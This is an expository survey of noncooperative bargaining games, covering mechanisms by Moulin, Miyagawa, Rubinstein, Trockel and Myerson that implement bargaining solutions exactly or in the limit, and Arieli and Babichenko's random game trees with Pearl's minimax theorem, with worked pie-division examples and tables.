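1. Player 1 names a pair of probabilities, p₁ and p₂, that add up to at least 1.
2. Player 2 agrees to this pair or replaces it with another for which W has the same value. Call the resulting pair (q₁, q₂). If he agreed, he moves next. If he replaced the pair, Player 1 does.
3. The player who moves names an agreement and chooses to quit or stay. Quitting ends the game, and the agreement takes effect with that player's probability, q₁ or q₂. Otherwise the players get disagreement. Staying turns the agreement into a proposal.
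4. The other player accepts the proposal or names a different agreement, which takes effect with his or her own probability. Again, the alternative is disagreement.

Only the second stage depends on the solution. The pairs that Player 2 may choose in that stage form an indifference curve of W, along which W is constant.

In the last stage, a player who rejects a proposal names their favourite agreement, which is worth q₁ to Player 1 or q₂ to Player 2 and leaves the proposer with nothing. Each player therefore accepts any proposal worth at least their own probability.

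Suppose Player 1 moves at the third stage. She can get q₁ by quitting, which leaves Player 2 with nothing. If she stays, she has to offer him at least q₂. She stays only if some agreement gives her at least q₁ and him at least q₂, and she then proposes the efficient agreement that gives him exactly q₂.

At the second stage, Player 2 wants q₂ as high as possible without making Player 1 prefer to quit. He therefore moves along the indifference curve, raising q₂ and lowering q₁, until he reaches the highest feasible point on it.

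In the pie example with W = v₁ × v₂, suppose Player 1 names (0.5, 0.6), whose product is 0.3. Player 2 replaces it with a pair close to (0.38, 0.79), which has the same product and lies on the efficient frontier, and Player 1 ends up with about 0.38 of the pie. If she had named a pair with a product of 0.37, he would have had fewer pairs to choose from, and she would have got about 0.55. She does best by naming a pair on the highest indifference curve of W that still touches the feasible set. Pairs on that curve have a product of about 0.385, and the curve touches the frontier where her share is 2/3, which is the Nash solution.

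She might try to go further and name (1, 1). Player 2 can't replace this pair, since no other has a product of 1, but he can agree to it. Agreeing gives him the next move, and he uses it to quit and take everything, as she would have done if she had moved next. The same reply protects him against any other curve that lies wholly outside the feasible set.

The outcome depends on W. In the same pie, Player 1 gets about 0.618 if W is the smaller of the two utilities and 0.75 if W is their sum. The designer chooses W but doesn't need to know which feasible point maximises it, because the players find that point.

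Miyagawa requires the frontier to be strictly curved, as it is for this pie. This excludes sets with straight edges, such as the one with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0, 1), because straight edges can create ties. He also makes the same assumption as Moulin about favourite agreements. He concedes that, as in Howard's game, players may have no best reply if a later mover breaks ties the wrong way. He considers this undesirable, although every subgame has an equilibrium.

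The general theory of implementation would not have been enough to establish these results. Miyagawa finds that every bargaining solution satisfies Abreu and Sen's necessary condition for implementation in subgame perfect equilibrium. Moore and Repullo's sufficient condition holds for essentially all of Miyagawa's solutions when the players divide a good, but it fails for all of them in some other settings, where his games still work. His games also avoid whole-number contests like the one in Vartiainen's construction.

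Miyagawa's game reaches the Nash solution with the same extreme threats that Moulin used, where a player who rejects an offer may get to take everything. Such threats are therefore not peculiar to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Serrano contrasts Moulin's game with games for the Nash solution in which proposals and counterproposals stay close to the final agreement. He connects this contrast with Nash's idea that a solution should involve no "action at a distance", and with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution's dependence on each player's best possible payoff. The connection fits the games he compares, but it does not extend to Miyagawa's.

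### When bids are not enough

Some solutions need more complicated games. The lexicographic maxmin solution first maximises the normalised utility of the worst-off player, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. It coincides with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for two players but can differ from it for three or more.

Goel and Krishnaswamy show that the obvious extension of Moulin's game fails for this solution. Each player bids a list of utilities, one for each player, and the best list by the lexicographic standard wins. A losing player can reject the winner's proposal and get their favourite agreement with the probability listed for them, so nobody can safely promise the others too much. But the winner faces no such risk from the number he lists for himself. In an example where the solution gives three players 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, Player 2 can bid (0.6, 1, 0.65). Player 3 can't outbid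 him without promising the other two more than is possible, so there is an equilibrium in which she gets only 0.65.

Their own game has each player name an outcome and then runs a knockout tournament among them. Each match is a smaller game in which the players choose between two outcomes by bidding and accepting or rejecting proposals. The lexicographic maxmin solution wins every match against a different outcome, so it is the only subgame perfect outcome of the tournament. Under the full rules, the number of rounds grows like n² log n for n players.

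### Vetoes over a finite list

In Anbarci (1993), *Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution*, two players bargain over a finite list of alternatives without lotteries. Player 1 offers one of them, and Player 2 accepts or vetoes it. After a veto, Player 2 makes a counteroffer from the alternatives that remain, and the players keep alternating until one accepts an offer. If they veto the whole list, they get the disagreement outcome.

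The subgame perfect outcome is unique. It matches the area monotonic solution only in the limit as the number of alternatives grows, provided that they are uniformly distributed over the bargaining set. *The area monotonic solution to the cooperative bargaining problem* (Anbarci and Bigelow, 1994) defines the solution as the point on the frontier where a straight line from the disagreement point divides the bargaining set into two equal areas. Kıbrıs gives an equivalent definition, in which the area of the alternatives that Player 1 prefers to the solution equals the area of those that Player 2 prefers. When the alternatives are evenly spread, each player therefore has about the same number to veto. For the pie, Player 1's share is about 0.645, between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash shares.

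The result doesn't depend on one particular order of offers and vetoes. Anbarci (2006), in *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution*, finds that several other procedures with alternating moves converge to the same point. However, the even spread must be in payoffs, as with Arieli and Babichenko's uniform draw. Evenly spaced divisions of a pie would not qualify, because they all lie on the frontier, not inside the set.

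Of the earlier games, Anbarci's is therefore the closest to Arieli and Babichenko's, but in theirs the players reach an outcome without proposing or approving anything. Arieli and Babichenko observe that in all the earlier mechanisms they cite, including those of Moulin, Howard, Anbarci and Miyagawa, players propose agreements that others have to approve.

Moulin's and Howard's games also need a lot of structure, because each lottery must have the right probability and come at the right point. Miyagawa's game can implement many solutions, but only because the designer writes the function she wants to maximise into the second stage, and the designer in Arieli and Babichenko's model has no such function.

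## Games of offers that approach the Nash solution

Moulin's, Howard's and Miyagawa's games implement their target solutions exactly, but most negotiators exchange offers and counteroffers. Games that copy this exchange usually produce outcomes slightly different from the Nash solution. The difference shrinks as disagreement between offers does less harm to the players, so these games are examples of limit implementation.

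Nash's 1953 negotiation game already relied on a limit. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a version in which both players simultaneously make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they demanded; otherwise, both get the disagreement outcome. Every efficient division is an equilibrium, since asking for more would make the demands incompatible and asking for less would gain nothing. Nash narrowed the outcomes by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible.

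Suppose again that Player 1 values a share x of the pie at x, while Player 2 values the rest at √(1 − x), so the Nash solution gives Player 1 two-thirds of the pie. If the chance of a deal depends on the total demanded, a small extra demand reduces that chance by the same amount whichever player makes it. In equilibrium, the extra demand must therefore raise each player's payoff from a deal by the same percentage. Asking for another hundredth of the pie raises Player 1's payoff by about 1/x percent and Player 2's by about 1/(2(1 − x)) percent. These percentages are equal when x = 2/3.

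Nash's game assumes that both players can commit to their demands. Binmore and his co-authors share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about this, because an opponent can ignore a "final" offer if whoever made it would rather keep talking.

### Alternating offers

In Rubinstein (1982), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, player 1 proposes a division. Player 2 either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They continue to take turns, with no deadline, until one of them accepts.

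Something must make delay costly, or neither player would have a reason to settle. In Rubinstein's game, the players are impatient. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare this with a game in which the players don't mind waiting but talks may break down. After each rejection, talks continue with probability δ, and otherwise both players get disagreement. (Here δ is a probability, not a distance from the target.)

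Backward induction has nowhere to start because there is no last round. But the game looks the same every time the same player proposes, so we can look for an equilibrium in which the proposals never change. Let a be the share that Player 1 always proposes for herself, and b the share that Player 2 always proposes for her. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and rejecting:

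b = δa

√(1 − a) = δ√(1 − b).

The first condition holds because Player 1 can reject b and get a in the next round if talks continue. The second is the same condition for Player 2. Squaring it gives 1 − a = δ²(1 − b), and replacing b with δa gives

a = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

When δ is 0.9, Player 1 proposes to keep 0.701 of the pie, and Player 2 would offer her 0.631. When δ is 0.99, these shares are 0.670 and 0.663. Player 1 moves first and Player 2 accepts at once, so Player 1's proposal is the outcome.

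Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, rules out other equilibria, including those in which proposals depend on what happened earlier, by repeatedly tightening the limits on what each player can expect. For example, Player 2 can never get more than the whole pie, so if δ = 0.9, rejecting an offer is worth at most 0.9 to him. He therefore accepts any share above 0.81, and Player 1 can count on 0.19 whenever she proposes.

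But then she would never accept less than 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171 from him, so he can get at most 0.829 of the pie when he proposes. This makes rejection less attractive to him and raises the share she can count on to 0.329. Repeating the argument gives 0.429, then 0.503, and so on up to 0.701. The same reasoning applied to the most she could get gives 0.919, 0.860, 0.817, and so on down to 0.701, so no other outcome is possible.

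This argument needs finely divisible offers. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues consider two equally patient players who value money at its face amount and can split a dollar only into whole cents. If δ is above 0.99, every division of the dollar is a subgame perfect outcome, because waiting another round loses a player less than one cent, the smallest possible concession. A designer who reduces the friction must therefore also allow finer offers to keep the prediction unique.

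### Why the proposals meet at the Nash solution

The two conditions also imply that both proposals have the same Nash product:

a × √(1 − a) = a × δ√(1 − b) = b × √(1 − b).

The first step uses Player 2's condition and the second uses Player 1's. When δ is 0.9, both products are about 0.383. The largest product is about 0.385, at a share of 2/3. Since the product rises up to 2/3 and falls after it, two different shares with the same product must lie on opposite sides of 2/3. Their ratio is δ, so as δ approaches 1, both shares converge to 2/3, the Nash solution.

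This argument holds for any two utility functions, not just the square root. A player who rejects an offer loses a fraction 1 − δ of the payoff from his or her own next proposal. Moving from one player's proposal to the other's therefore multiplies one payoff by δ and divides the other by δ, which leaves their product unchanged. On a graph of payoffs, as Manea describes it, the two proposals lie where a hyperbola crosses the efficient frontier. As δ approaches 1, the hyperbola moves outwards until it just touches the frontier, at the Nash solution.

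A small friction also answers two objections that the 1989 survey raises to the game. One is that the first proposer has an advantage, but this disappears as the friction goes to zero. The other is that it seems odd for a player who has just refused an offer to wait a fixed period before making a counteroffer, but a very short wait hardly constrains anyone.

### What makes delay costly

The limit depends on why the players want to avoid delay. Binmore and colleagues conclude in their 1986 paper that both their games approach the Nash solution, provided the utilities reflect the players' reason for settling and the disagreement point is the appropriate one. If the players fear a breakdown, the utilities measure their attitudes to risk and the disagreement point is what they get after a breakdown, which gives the solution that Nash's axioms describe.

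If the players are impatient, the utilities measure their attitudes to delay. Suppose Player 2 values a share s received after t rounds at √s × δᵗ. Squaring this gives s × (δ²)ᵗ, which ranks all combinations of share and delay in the same order. We can therefore also describe him as valuing a share at its size but being twice as impatient as Player 1. His behaviour is the same under both descriptions, and Player 1 still gets close to 2/3 when δ is close to 1.

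Under the second description, however, the Nash solution would be 1/2. What the game approaches is an asymmetric Nash solution, which maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−α)

for some weight α between 0 and 1. A weight of 1/2 gives the ordinary Nash solution. Vartiainen notes that asymmetric solutions satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. In a game with impatient players, each player's weight is inversely proportional to his or her discount rate, the rate at which future payoffs lose value. If both value a share at its size and their discount rates are r₁ and r₂, Player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is 2/3 when Player 2's rate is twice hers.

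A designer who wants the ordinary Nash solution is therefore better off relying on a risk of breakdown than on the players' impatience, because she can impose the same risk on both players but can't make them equally patient.

The outcome doesn't approach a Nash solution if players instead lose a fixed amount in each round without agreement, a case Rubinstein also studied. Player 1 gets the whole pie if her cost is lower, however small the difference, and only a share equal to Player 2's cost if hers is higher. If the costs are equal and fairly small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the players reject offers before they agree. According to the 1989 survey, these delays need not disappear even as the time between offers shrinks to zero.

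Players may also be able to leave for a deal elsewhere. Economists who study wage negotiations often treat such an outside option as the disagreement point. Suppose two risk-neutral players share a pie of size 1 and Player 1 could get 0.3 elsewhere. With (0.3, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would give her 0.65. But in the game of alternating offers with a small friction, she can expect about 0.5 if she stays, so her threat to leave for 0.3 is not credible and doesn't change the outcome. If she could get 0.6 elsewhere, Player 2 would have to give her 0.6.

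This conclusion holds when players can leave only after refusing an offer. If they can also leave after the opponent refuses theirs, they can threaten to walk out if their offer is refused. Avner Shaked found that this game has several equilibria, and the opponent believes the threat in only some of them.

### Choosing the proposer at random

The players need not take turns. Suppose a fair coin chooses the proposer in every round, and talks again continue with probability δ after a rejection. A player who rejects an offer now has only an even chance of making the next one. Player 1's condition becomes

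b = δ(a + b)/2,

which gives b = ra, where r = δ/(2 − δ). Player 2's condition becomes √(1 − a) = r√(1 − b) in the same way. These are the earlier conditions with r in place of δ, so Player 1 proposes to keep (1 − r²)/(1 − r³).

The table gives Player 1's share under each player's proposal. The fair-coin columns come from solving these two conditions, not from a published source.

| δ | Taking turns: Player 1 proposes | Taking turns: Player 2 proposes | Fair coin: Player 1 proposes | Fair coin: Player 2 proposes |
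|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.923 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.731 | 0.598 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

The limit is the same, but the proposer's advantage is larger at every δ, because r is smaller than δ. A player who might not make the next offer has less to gain from rejecting the current one. The outcome now also depends on the first coin toss, but when the friction is small, both possible outcomes are close to 2/3.

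A biased coin changes the limit. If Player 1 proposes with probability p in each round, her condition is b = δ(pa + (1 − p)b), which rearranges to

p × (a − b)/b = (1 − δ)/δ.

Write v for Player 2's payoff when he accepts her proposal and w for his payoff from his own. His condition rearranges to

(1 − p) × (w − v)/v = (1 − δ)/δ.

The left-hand sides are therefore equal, so p times the proportional change in Player 1's payoff between the two proposals equals (1 − p) times the proportional change in Player 2's. As the proposals converge, this becomes the condition for maximising the asymmetric Nash product with weight p on Player 1. In the pie example, her share tends to 2p/(1 + p), which falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if she proposes a third of the time instead of half. With this lower probability and δ = 0.99, the two proposals give her 0.509 and 0.494.

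For two equally patient players whose utility equals their share, Manea finds that Player 1's expected payoff is exactly p for every δ. The coin's bias thus measures bargaining power, and a designer can move the limit anywhere along the frontier by changing that bias.

### Three or more players

With three players, the game of alternating offers no longer has a unique equilibrium outcome. In an example by Shaked that the 1989 survey describes, three players take turns to propose divisions of a pie, and agreement requires both other players to accept. Payoffs shrink by a factor δ in each round. If δ is at least 1/2, any division can be the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

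The players keep to the agreed division because they expect any greedier offer to be rejected. If a proposer asks for more than the agreed share, at least one of the other two players is offered less than half of the pie. Everyone expects that player to receive the whole pie in the next round, which is worth at least half of the pie now, so that player rejects the offer. The proposer therefore gains nothing by asking for more, even if the agreed share is zero.

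Many economists restore a single prediction by considering only stationary strategies, in which players ignore the history of the game. The three players' shares are then in the proportions 1 : δ : δ² and become equal as δ approaches 1. More generally, Vartiainen reports that stationary equilibria approach the Nash solution if the efficient frontier is smooth.

The restriction to stationary strategies is hard to defend. If Player 1 is supposed to offer an equal split but has always demanded 60 percent, stationarity requires the others to keep expecting an equal split next time. Vartiainen describes an alternative by Krishna and Serrano, in which players who accept an offer can leave with their shares while the others continue. This game has a unique outcome without the restriction because two-player bargaining does.

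Convergence to the Nash solution also depends on the frontier being smooth. In an example from Vartiainen, three players can reach any payoffs for which u₁ plus the larger of u₂ and u₃ is at most 1. Players 2 and 3 are not rivals, because a gain for one does not reduce the other's payoff. The stationary proposals approach (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), as if Player 1 faced a single opponent. The Nash solution instead maximises the product of all three payoffs, which here becomes u₁(1 − u₁)², and gives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

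Larger groups can also split up. Okada's *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games* studies a game in which a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a plan for it, and each rejection carries a small risk that bargaining breaks down. If everyone joins a single coalition in a stationary equilibrium, they agree on the asymmetric Nash solution, with the proposal probabilities as weights. To rule out splits, Okada requires that no coalition can gain by leaving when the players who remain would reach a Nash solution of their own. Apart from a technical condition, this requirement is necessary and sufficient for the players to agree on the Nash solution.

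### Deadlines and the Raiffa solution

Setting a deadline is another way to avoid too many equilibria, because it gives backward induction a place to start. Rausser and Simon (1992), in *A noncooperative model of collective decision making*, study a game with many players, randomly chosen proposers and a fixed number of rounds, and then let that number grow. They admit that without a deadline, any outcome can be an equilibrium. With deadlines, the outcomes converge on a single policy whenever agreement must be unanimous and the players are risk-averse. They also think deadlines are realistic, since wage negotiators often settle only hours before a strike.

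In Ambrus and Lu (2013), *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining*, players get chances to propose at random moments before a deadline, and a coalition can settle on its own. The model covers games in which larger coalitions have a growing advantage. As the deadline moves further away and the players become more patient, their payoffs approach a point in the core, where no group can do better by acting alone. Changing how often each player gets to propose can produce every point in the core.

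A deadline affects both which agreement two players reach and whether the prediction is unique. Trockel describes a game by Roger Myerson in which a fair coin chooses the proposer in each of k rounds. Delay does not reduce the value of an agreement, and talks never break down early, but the players receive the disagreement outcome if the last round ends without a deal.

In the last round, the proposer takes the whole pie. Before the coin toss, each player therefore expects a payoff of 0.5. One round earlier, Player 1 can offer Player 2 a quarter of the pie, which is worth 0.5 to him, and keep 0.75. If he proposes, he offers her 0.5 and keeps the other half, which is worth 0.707 to him. Their expected payoffs with two rounds left are the averages, 0.625 for her and 0.604 for him. The same step applies to each earlier round:

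| Rounds left | Player 1 proposes for herself | Player 2 proposes for her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.630 | 0.630 |

The proposals settle at about 0.630. The corresponding payoffs are the discrete Raiffa solution, which Howard Raiffa proposed in the early 1950s. Its procedure starts at the disagreement point and finds the most each player could get without reducing the other's current payoff. It then moves to the average of these two extreme outcomes and repeats the step until the agreement is efficient.

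Driesen, Eccles and Wegner (2017), in *A non-cooperative foundation for the continuous Raiffa solution*, study a second version of Raiffa's solution, in which the players move towards the frontier in infinitely small steps. They obtain it from a game in which a player who rejects an offer has to wait a random time before making the next one, and may still be waiting at the deadline. For the pie, solving Raiffa's equation gives Player 1 a share of about 0.654.

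Myerson's game and the game that leads to 2/3 both use a fair coin, but players have different reasons to settle. The game that leads to 2/3 has a deadline, and the extreme offers of its last round influence every earlier offer. Myerson's game has a risk of breakdown and no deadline, and players only compare each offer with the similar offers that may follow it.

If a game has both a deadline and a risk of breakdown, the result depends on which limit is taken first. Player 1's share approaches 2/3 if the number of rounds grows first and the risk then shrinks, and 0.630 if the risk disappears first. With δ = 0.99, backward induction gives Player 1 an expected share of about 0.63 when four rounds are left and about 0.665 when two hundred are left.

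### From approximate to exact support

Trockel turns Myerson's approximate result into an exact one by letting a player choose how long the game lasts. A fair coin selects one player to propose an agreement. The other player either accepts it or rejects it and names a whole number k, and after a rejection they play Myerson's game with k rounds. Suppose Player 1 proposes to keep 0.7 of the pie. Player 2 would get 0.548 by accepting, but he expects 0.604 from a game with two rounds and 0.608 from one with three. He therefore rejects any proposal that gives him less than the Raiffa solution, and the proposer can do no better than to offer that solution at once.

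Player 2 has no best k, because each extra round slightly raises his expected payoff. The game therefore has no subgame perfect equilibrium. Trockel first uses a weaker concept, weakly subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires equilibrium play only in subgames that have an equilibrium. He defends it with the example of someone who can either lose 50 or name any whole number and win that amount. No choice is best, because there is no largest whole number, but nobody would choose the loss for that reason.

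For readers who find this unconvincing, he also changes the game so that both players must submit a proposal and a complete plan of responses before they learn who will propose. Player 2 then never faces the choice of k on its own, and the Raiffa solution is the outcome of an ordinary subgame perfect equilibrium.

Duman and Trockel do the same for the Nash solution, modifying Rubinstein's game first to get an exact result with weakly subgame perfect equilibrium and then again to get one with subgame perfect equilibrium. They also give a general rule for converting approximate results into exact ones. In their terms, the limit results of Binmore and others provide approximate support for the Nash solution, because the equilibrium payoffs of a sequence of games converge to it. Exact support requires a single game whose equilibrium payoffs equal the solution.

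Duman and Trockel observe that economists have often interpreted the limit results as implementation. They reject this interpretation, as they do for their own exact games, because the designer would have to rule out almost all preferences in advance.

For the pie, their objection is weaker against limit implementation than against exact implementation. The rules of alternating offers with a risk of breakdown involve only shares and probabilities, so a designer can use them without knowing the players' utility functions. The outcome approaches the Nash solution as δ approaches 1 for any risk-neutral or risk-averse players, but no single δ brings the outcome close to the Nash solution for all of them. When δ is 0.99, two risk-neutral players agree on a share of 0.503 for Player 1, close to the Nash share of 1/2. If both players instead value a share s at s^0.01, which makes them extremely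 risk-averse, the Nash share is still 1/2, but Player 1 gets 0.73.

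## Random game trees when the players' interests are opposed

Arieli and Babichenko replace offers with choices between left and right. The designer starts with a complete binary tree of depth n, which has 2ⁿ leaves. She draws the payoffs at each leaf independently from the same probability distribution, the leaf law. She also assigns a player to each node above the leaves, either by a fixed rule or by tossing a coin. The players see the whole tree, including every payoff and who controls each node, before the first move.

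A tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 nodes where a player moves. The outcome is random only for someone who hasn't seen the draw, such as the designer when she chooses the depth and the rule for assigning nodes. She wants to know where the outcome is likely to fall when the tree is deep.

The mathematics is simplest in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose each leaf gives Player 1 a payoff x between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and gives Player 2 −x. Adding 1 to all of Player 2's payoffs doesn't change his preferences, so each leaf is in effect a division of a pie of size 1. Every division is efficient because the players can't both gain. The remaining questions are whether the outcome settles near one point, and whether that point is the equal split that symmetry requires. The value of a game is Player 1's payoff at the subgame perfect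 outcome.

### Taking turns

In the alternating game, the players move in turn and Player 1 moves last. At the lowest nodes, she picks the larger of two payoffs. One level up, Player 2 picks the smaller of two such maxima, and so on up to the start.

To follow the value through the tree, fix a number x and let p be the probability that a branch is worth at most x. For a single leaf, p = x. When Player 1 chooses between two branches, she ends up with at most x only if both are worth at most x. The branches are independent, so this has probability p². When Player 2 chooses, the result is above x only if both branches are. If each branch is worth at most x with probability q, the result is therefore at most x with probability 1 − (1 − q)². Setting q = p² gives the effect of two levels together:

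φ(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴.

Every further pair of levels applies φ again. To see where this leads, we can factor the change that φ makes:

φ(p) − p = −p(1 − p)(1 − p − p²).

The change is zero when p is 0 or 1, or when p² + p = 1, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. When p is between 0 and 0.618, the change is negative, so the probability falls with each pair of levels. It must approach a limit that φ leaves unchanged, and the only such limit below 0.618 is 0. When p is above 0.618, the probability rises to 1 for the same reason. For any fixed margin, the value of a sufficiently deep tree is therefore within that margin of 0.618 with probability close to 1.

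The table shows how this happens for x = 0.5 and x = 0.7. The figures come from applying φ repeatedly, not from a published source.

| Depth | Chance that the value is at most 0.5 | Chance that it is at most 0.7 | Chance that it lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

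Player 1 gets more than half because she moves last. At the lowest nodes, she chooses between leaves that differ by 1/3 on average. Taking the better one gains her half of that difference, which raises her average payoff from 0.5 to 0.667. One level up, Player 2 chooses between two of her maxima, which are closer together, so his choice lowers her average by only 0.133, to 0.533. Her choice at the next level up adds 0.127, and his choice at the level above that subtracts 0.099. (These averages are also calculated from the recursion.) Each choice narrows the differences that remain, so the player who moves last gains the most.

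The same number appeared in Moulin's bidding game, but this is a coincidence. In the bidding game it depended on Player 2's attitude to risk, which does not affect the alternating game.

### Pearl's theorem

The result is older than Arieli and Babichenko's paper. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved it in 1980 while studying programs that play games such as chess. Ali Khan, Devroye and Neininger (2005) explain in *A Limit Law for the Root Value of Minimax Trees* that such a program can look only a limited number of moves ahead. It scores how good each position at that horizon looks, then works backwards as if the game ended there. Pearl treated these scores as independent random draws.

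His theorem covers any number of choices per move. Pearl uses the same random trees in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, along with the positive root of xᵈ + x − 1 = 0, where d is the number of choices. Martin and Stasiński (2018) state the general theorem in *Minimax Functions on Galton-Watson Trees*. If the leaf values are uniformly distributed, the value of the game converges to the only number strictly between 0 and 1 that satisfies x = 1 − (1 − xᵈ)ᵈ. With two choices, both equations give about 0.618.

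The leaf payoffs need not be uniformly distributed either. Ali Khan and colleagues require only that the distribution function be continuous and strictly increasing over the range of possible payoffs. Replacing each payoff with the probability that a random leaf is no better for Player 1 makes the payoffs uniform without changing how the players rank the leaves, so the equilibrium leads to the same leaf. The value therefore concentrates at the 0.618 quantile of the original payoff distribution.

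The designer's choice of leaf law therefore affects the outcome. If she draws a uniform number for each leaf and gives Player 1 its square as her share, small shares become more common and the outcome concentrates at 0.618², or about 0.38. Player 1 then gets less than half the pie, despite still having the advantage of moving last.

Independence between the leaves also matters. In *A noisy min-max game on trees*, Angel, Ray and Spinka (2026) study a game in which the players again take turns, but each branch carries a payment of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Player 1's payoff is the total along the path the players take. Leaves that are close together in the tree share most of their path, so their totals are similar. Angel and colleagues prove that the value is rarely far from zero, however long the game. But it does not appear to converge to a single number. For two branches per node,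 they compute that the value is 0 with probability 0.49, 2 with probability 0.29 and −2 with probability 0.18. They leave open whether the distribution converges in this case.

### How many winning leaves a player needs

A win-or-lose version of the game shows how large the last mover's advantage is. *A min-max random game on a graph that is not a tree* (Cardona-Tobón, Sturm and Swart, 2024) describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns and Bob moves last. Each leaf is a win for Bob with probability p and otherwise a win for Alice. Pearl's theorem shows that in a deep tree, Bob can almost certainly force a win if p is above about 0.382, and Alice can if p is below that threshold. At p = 0.4, most leaves are wins for Alice, yet Bob is almost certain to win.

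This restates the earlier result. If we call a leaf a win for Player 1 whenever it gives her more than x, she can secure more than x in a deep tree as long as more than 38.2 percent of leaves are wins. With uniform payoffs, this condition holds for any x below 0.618.

*Golden games* (Larsson and Babichenko, 2019) shows that exactly at the threshold, the player who moves first wins with probability 0.618 at every depth. The first mover also moves last when the depth is odd but not when it is even, so in the game with continuous payoffs, the chance that the value is at most 0.618 alternates between 0.618 and 0.382 as levels are added. The value still concentrates, because it gets ever closer to 0.618 whichever side it is on.

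Games at the threshold are also easy to overturn. Larsson and Babichenko find that changing the result at a single leaf would turn the loser into the winner in about 77 percent of deep trees. Away from the threshold, the proportion of trees that can be overturned with any fixed number of changes falls to zero.

Tossing a single coin to decide who moves first is one way to try to make the alternating game fair. *A Limit Theorem for Selectors* (Durango, Fernández and colleagues, 2014) analyses this for a win-or-lose game of fixed even length, where the second player moves last. If one player's share of winning leaves is between 0.382 and 0.618, the players are equally likely to be able to force a win. Outside that range, the player with more winning leaves almost certainly wins.

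When the players divide a pie using a deep tree, Player 1 is likely to get close to 0.618 if the coin lets her move last and close to 0.382 if it doesn't. Her average payoff is 1/2, but neither likely outcome is within 0.1 of it. A single coin toss therefore makes the expected split equal without bringing the actual outcome any closer to an equal split.

### A fair coin at every node

In the coin-toss game, the designer tosses a separate fair coin for every node and shows the players the results before they begin. With probability 1/2, Player 1 controls a given node and the chance of a value of at most x becomes p². With probability 1/2, Player 2 does and it becomes 2p − p². The average is

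½p² + ½(2p − p²) = p.

The two effects cancel exactly. If the leaves are uniformly distributed, so is the value of the tree, whether its depth is 1 or 100. Arieli and Babichenko note that for any leaf distribution, the value of the tree has the same distribution as a single leaf.

We can also see this directly. Suppose the two branches at a node are worth 0.3 and 0.8 to Player 1. Player 1 would take 0.8 and Player 2 would take 0.3, so if a fair coin decides who moves, each branch is equally likely. The same is true at every node, so before the coins are tossed, every leaf is equally likely to be the outcome. The small tree used earlier to compare assignments of nodes was an example, because the players ranked its leaves in opposite orders.

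The players may have to reason carefully to find their best moves, but to someone who sees neither the tree nor the coins, the outcome looks as if the designer had picked a leaf at random.

### Coins tossed during play

The results so far assume that the players know who will control every node. Suppose they instead toss a coin at each node they reach, and the winner chooses the branch. Players then have to compare branches by expected payoff, because they don't know who will make the later choices.

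Random-turn chess is one such game. *Endgames in bidding chess* (2017) describes a position in which White wins at once if White wins the next coin toss. If Black wins the toss, Black makes a move after which the following toss decides the game. White's chance of winning is the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4. In general, the value of a position is the average of its values after White's best move and after Black's best move.

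In a binary tree with opposed interests, the branch that is better for one player is worse for the other, so the two players always choose different branches. The value of a node is therefore the average of the values of its two branches, whichever is larger. Applying this from the bottom up shows that the value at the start is the average of all 2ⁿ leaves. This result is calculated from the recursion and not taken from a published source.

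A tree of depth two shows how the timing of the coin tosses affects play. The left branch leads to payoffs of 0.9 and 0.3 for Player 1, and the right branch leads to 0.7 and 0.6. If the coins are tossed during play, the branches are worth 0.6 and 0.65 to her, so Player 1 would go right and Player 2 would go left. The value is 0.625, the average of the four leaves. If the coins are tossed before play and give Player 1 control of the lower left node, she can be sure of 0.9 there, so she would go left.

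The average of many independent leaf payoffs is very predictable. At depth 10, its standard deviation is about 0.009, so the value before play is within 0.03 of 1/2 in more than 99 percent of trees. The players, however, receive the payoff at the leaf they reach, not this average. Each coin again makes the two branches equally likely, so every leaf is equally likely to be reached, and before the tree is drawn, Player 1's realised payoff is still uniform from 0 to 1.

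Tossing the coins later therefore makes the expected payoff concentrate, but the agreement does not. Under the earlier definitions, both versions are correct in expectation, but neither achieves high-probability implementation.

In *Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games*, Peres, Schramm and colleagues find the same pattern in games that aren't built from random payoffs. In one of them, two captains pick baseball teams from a list of players, tossing a coin before each pick to decide who chooses. If one captain has a best strategy, the other can copy it. Each player is then equally likely to join either team, so the copier does as well on average as if the teams had been formed at random. Since either captain can do this, neither can expect more. When no two choices are equally good, both captains have the same best pick, and every division of the players is equally likely.

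In their example, suppose only two of the players can pitch, and a team without a pitcher always loses. If the captains take turns, each can wait until the other picks a pitcher and then take the second one. If a coin toss decides who picks next, both captains must try to get the pitchers immediately, and there is an even chance that both end up on the same team.

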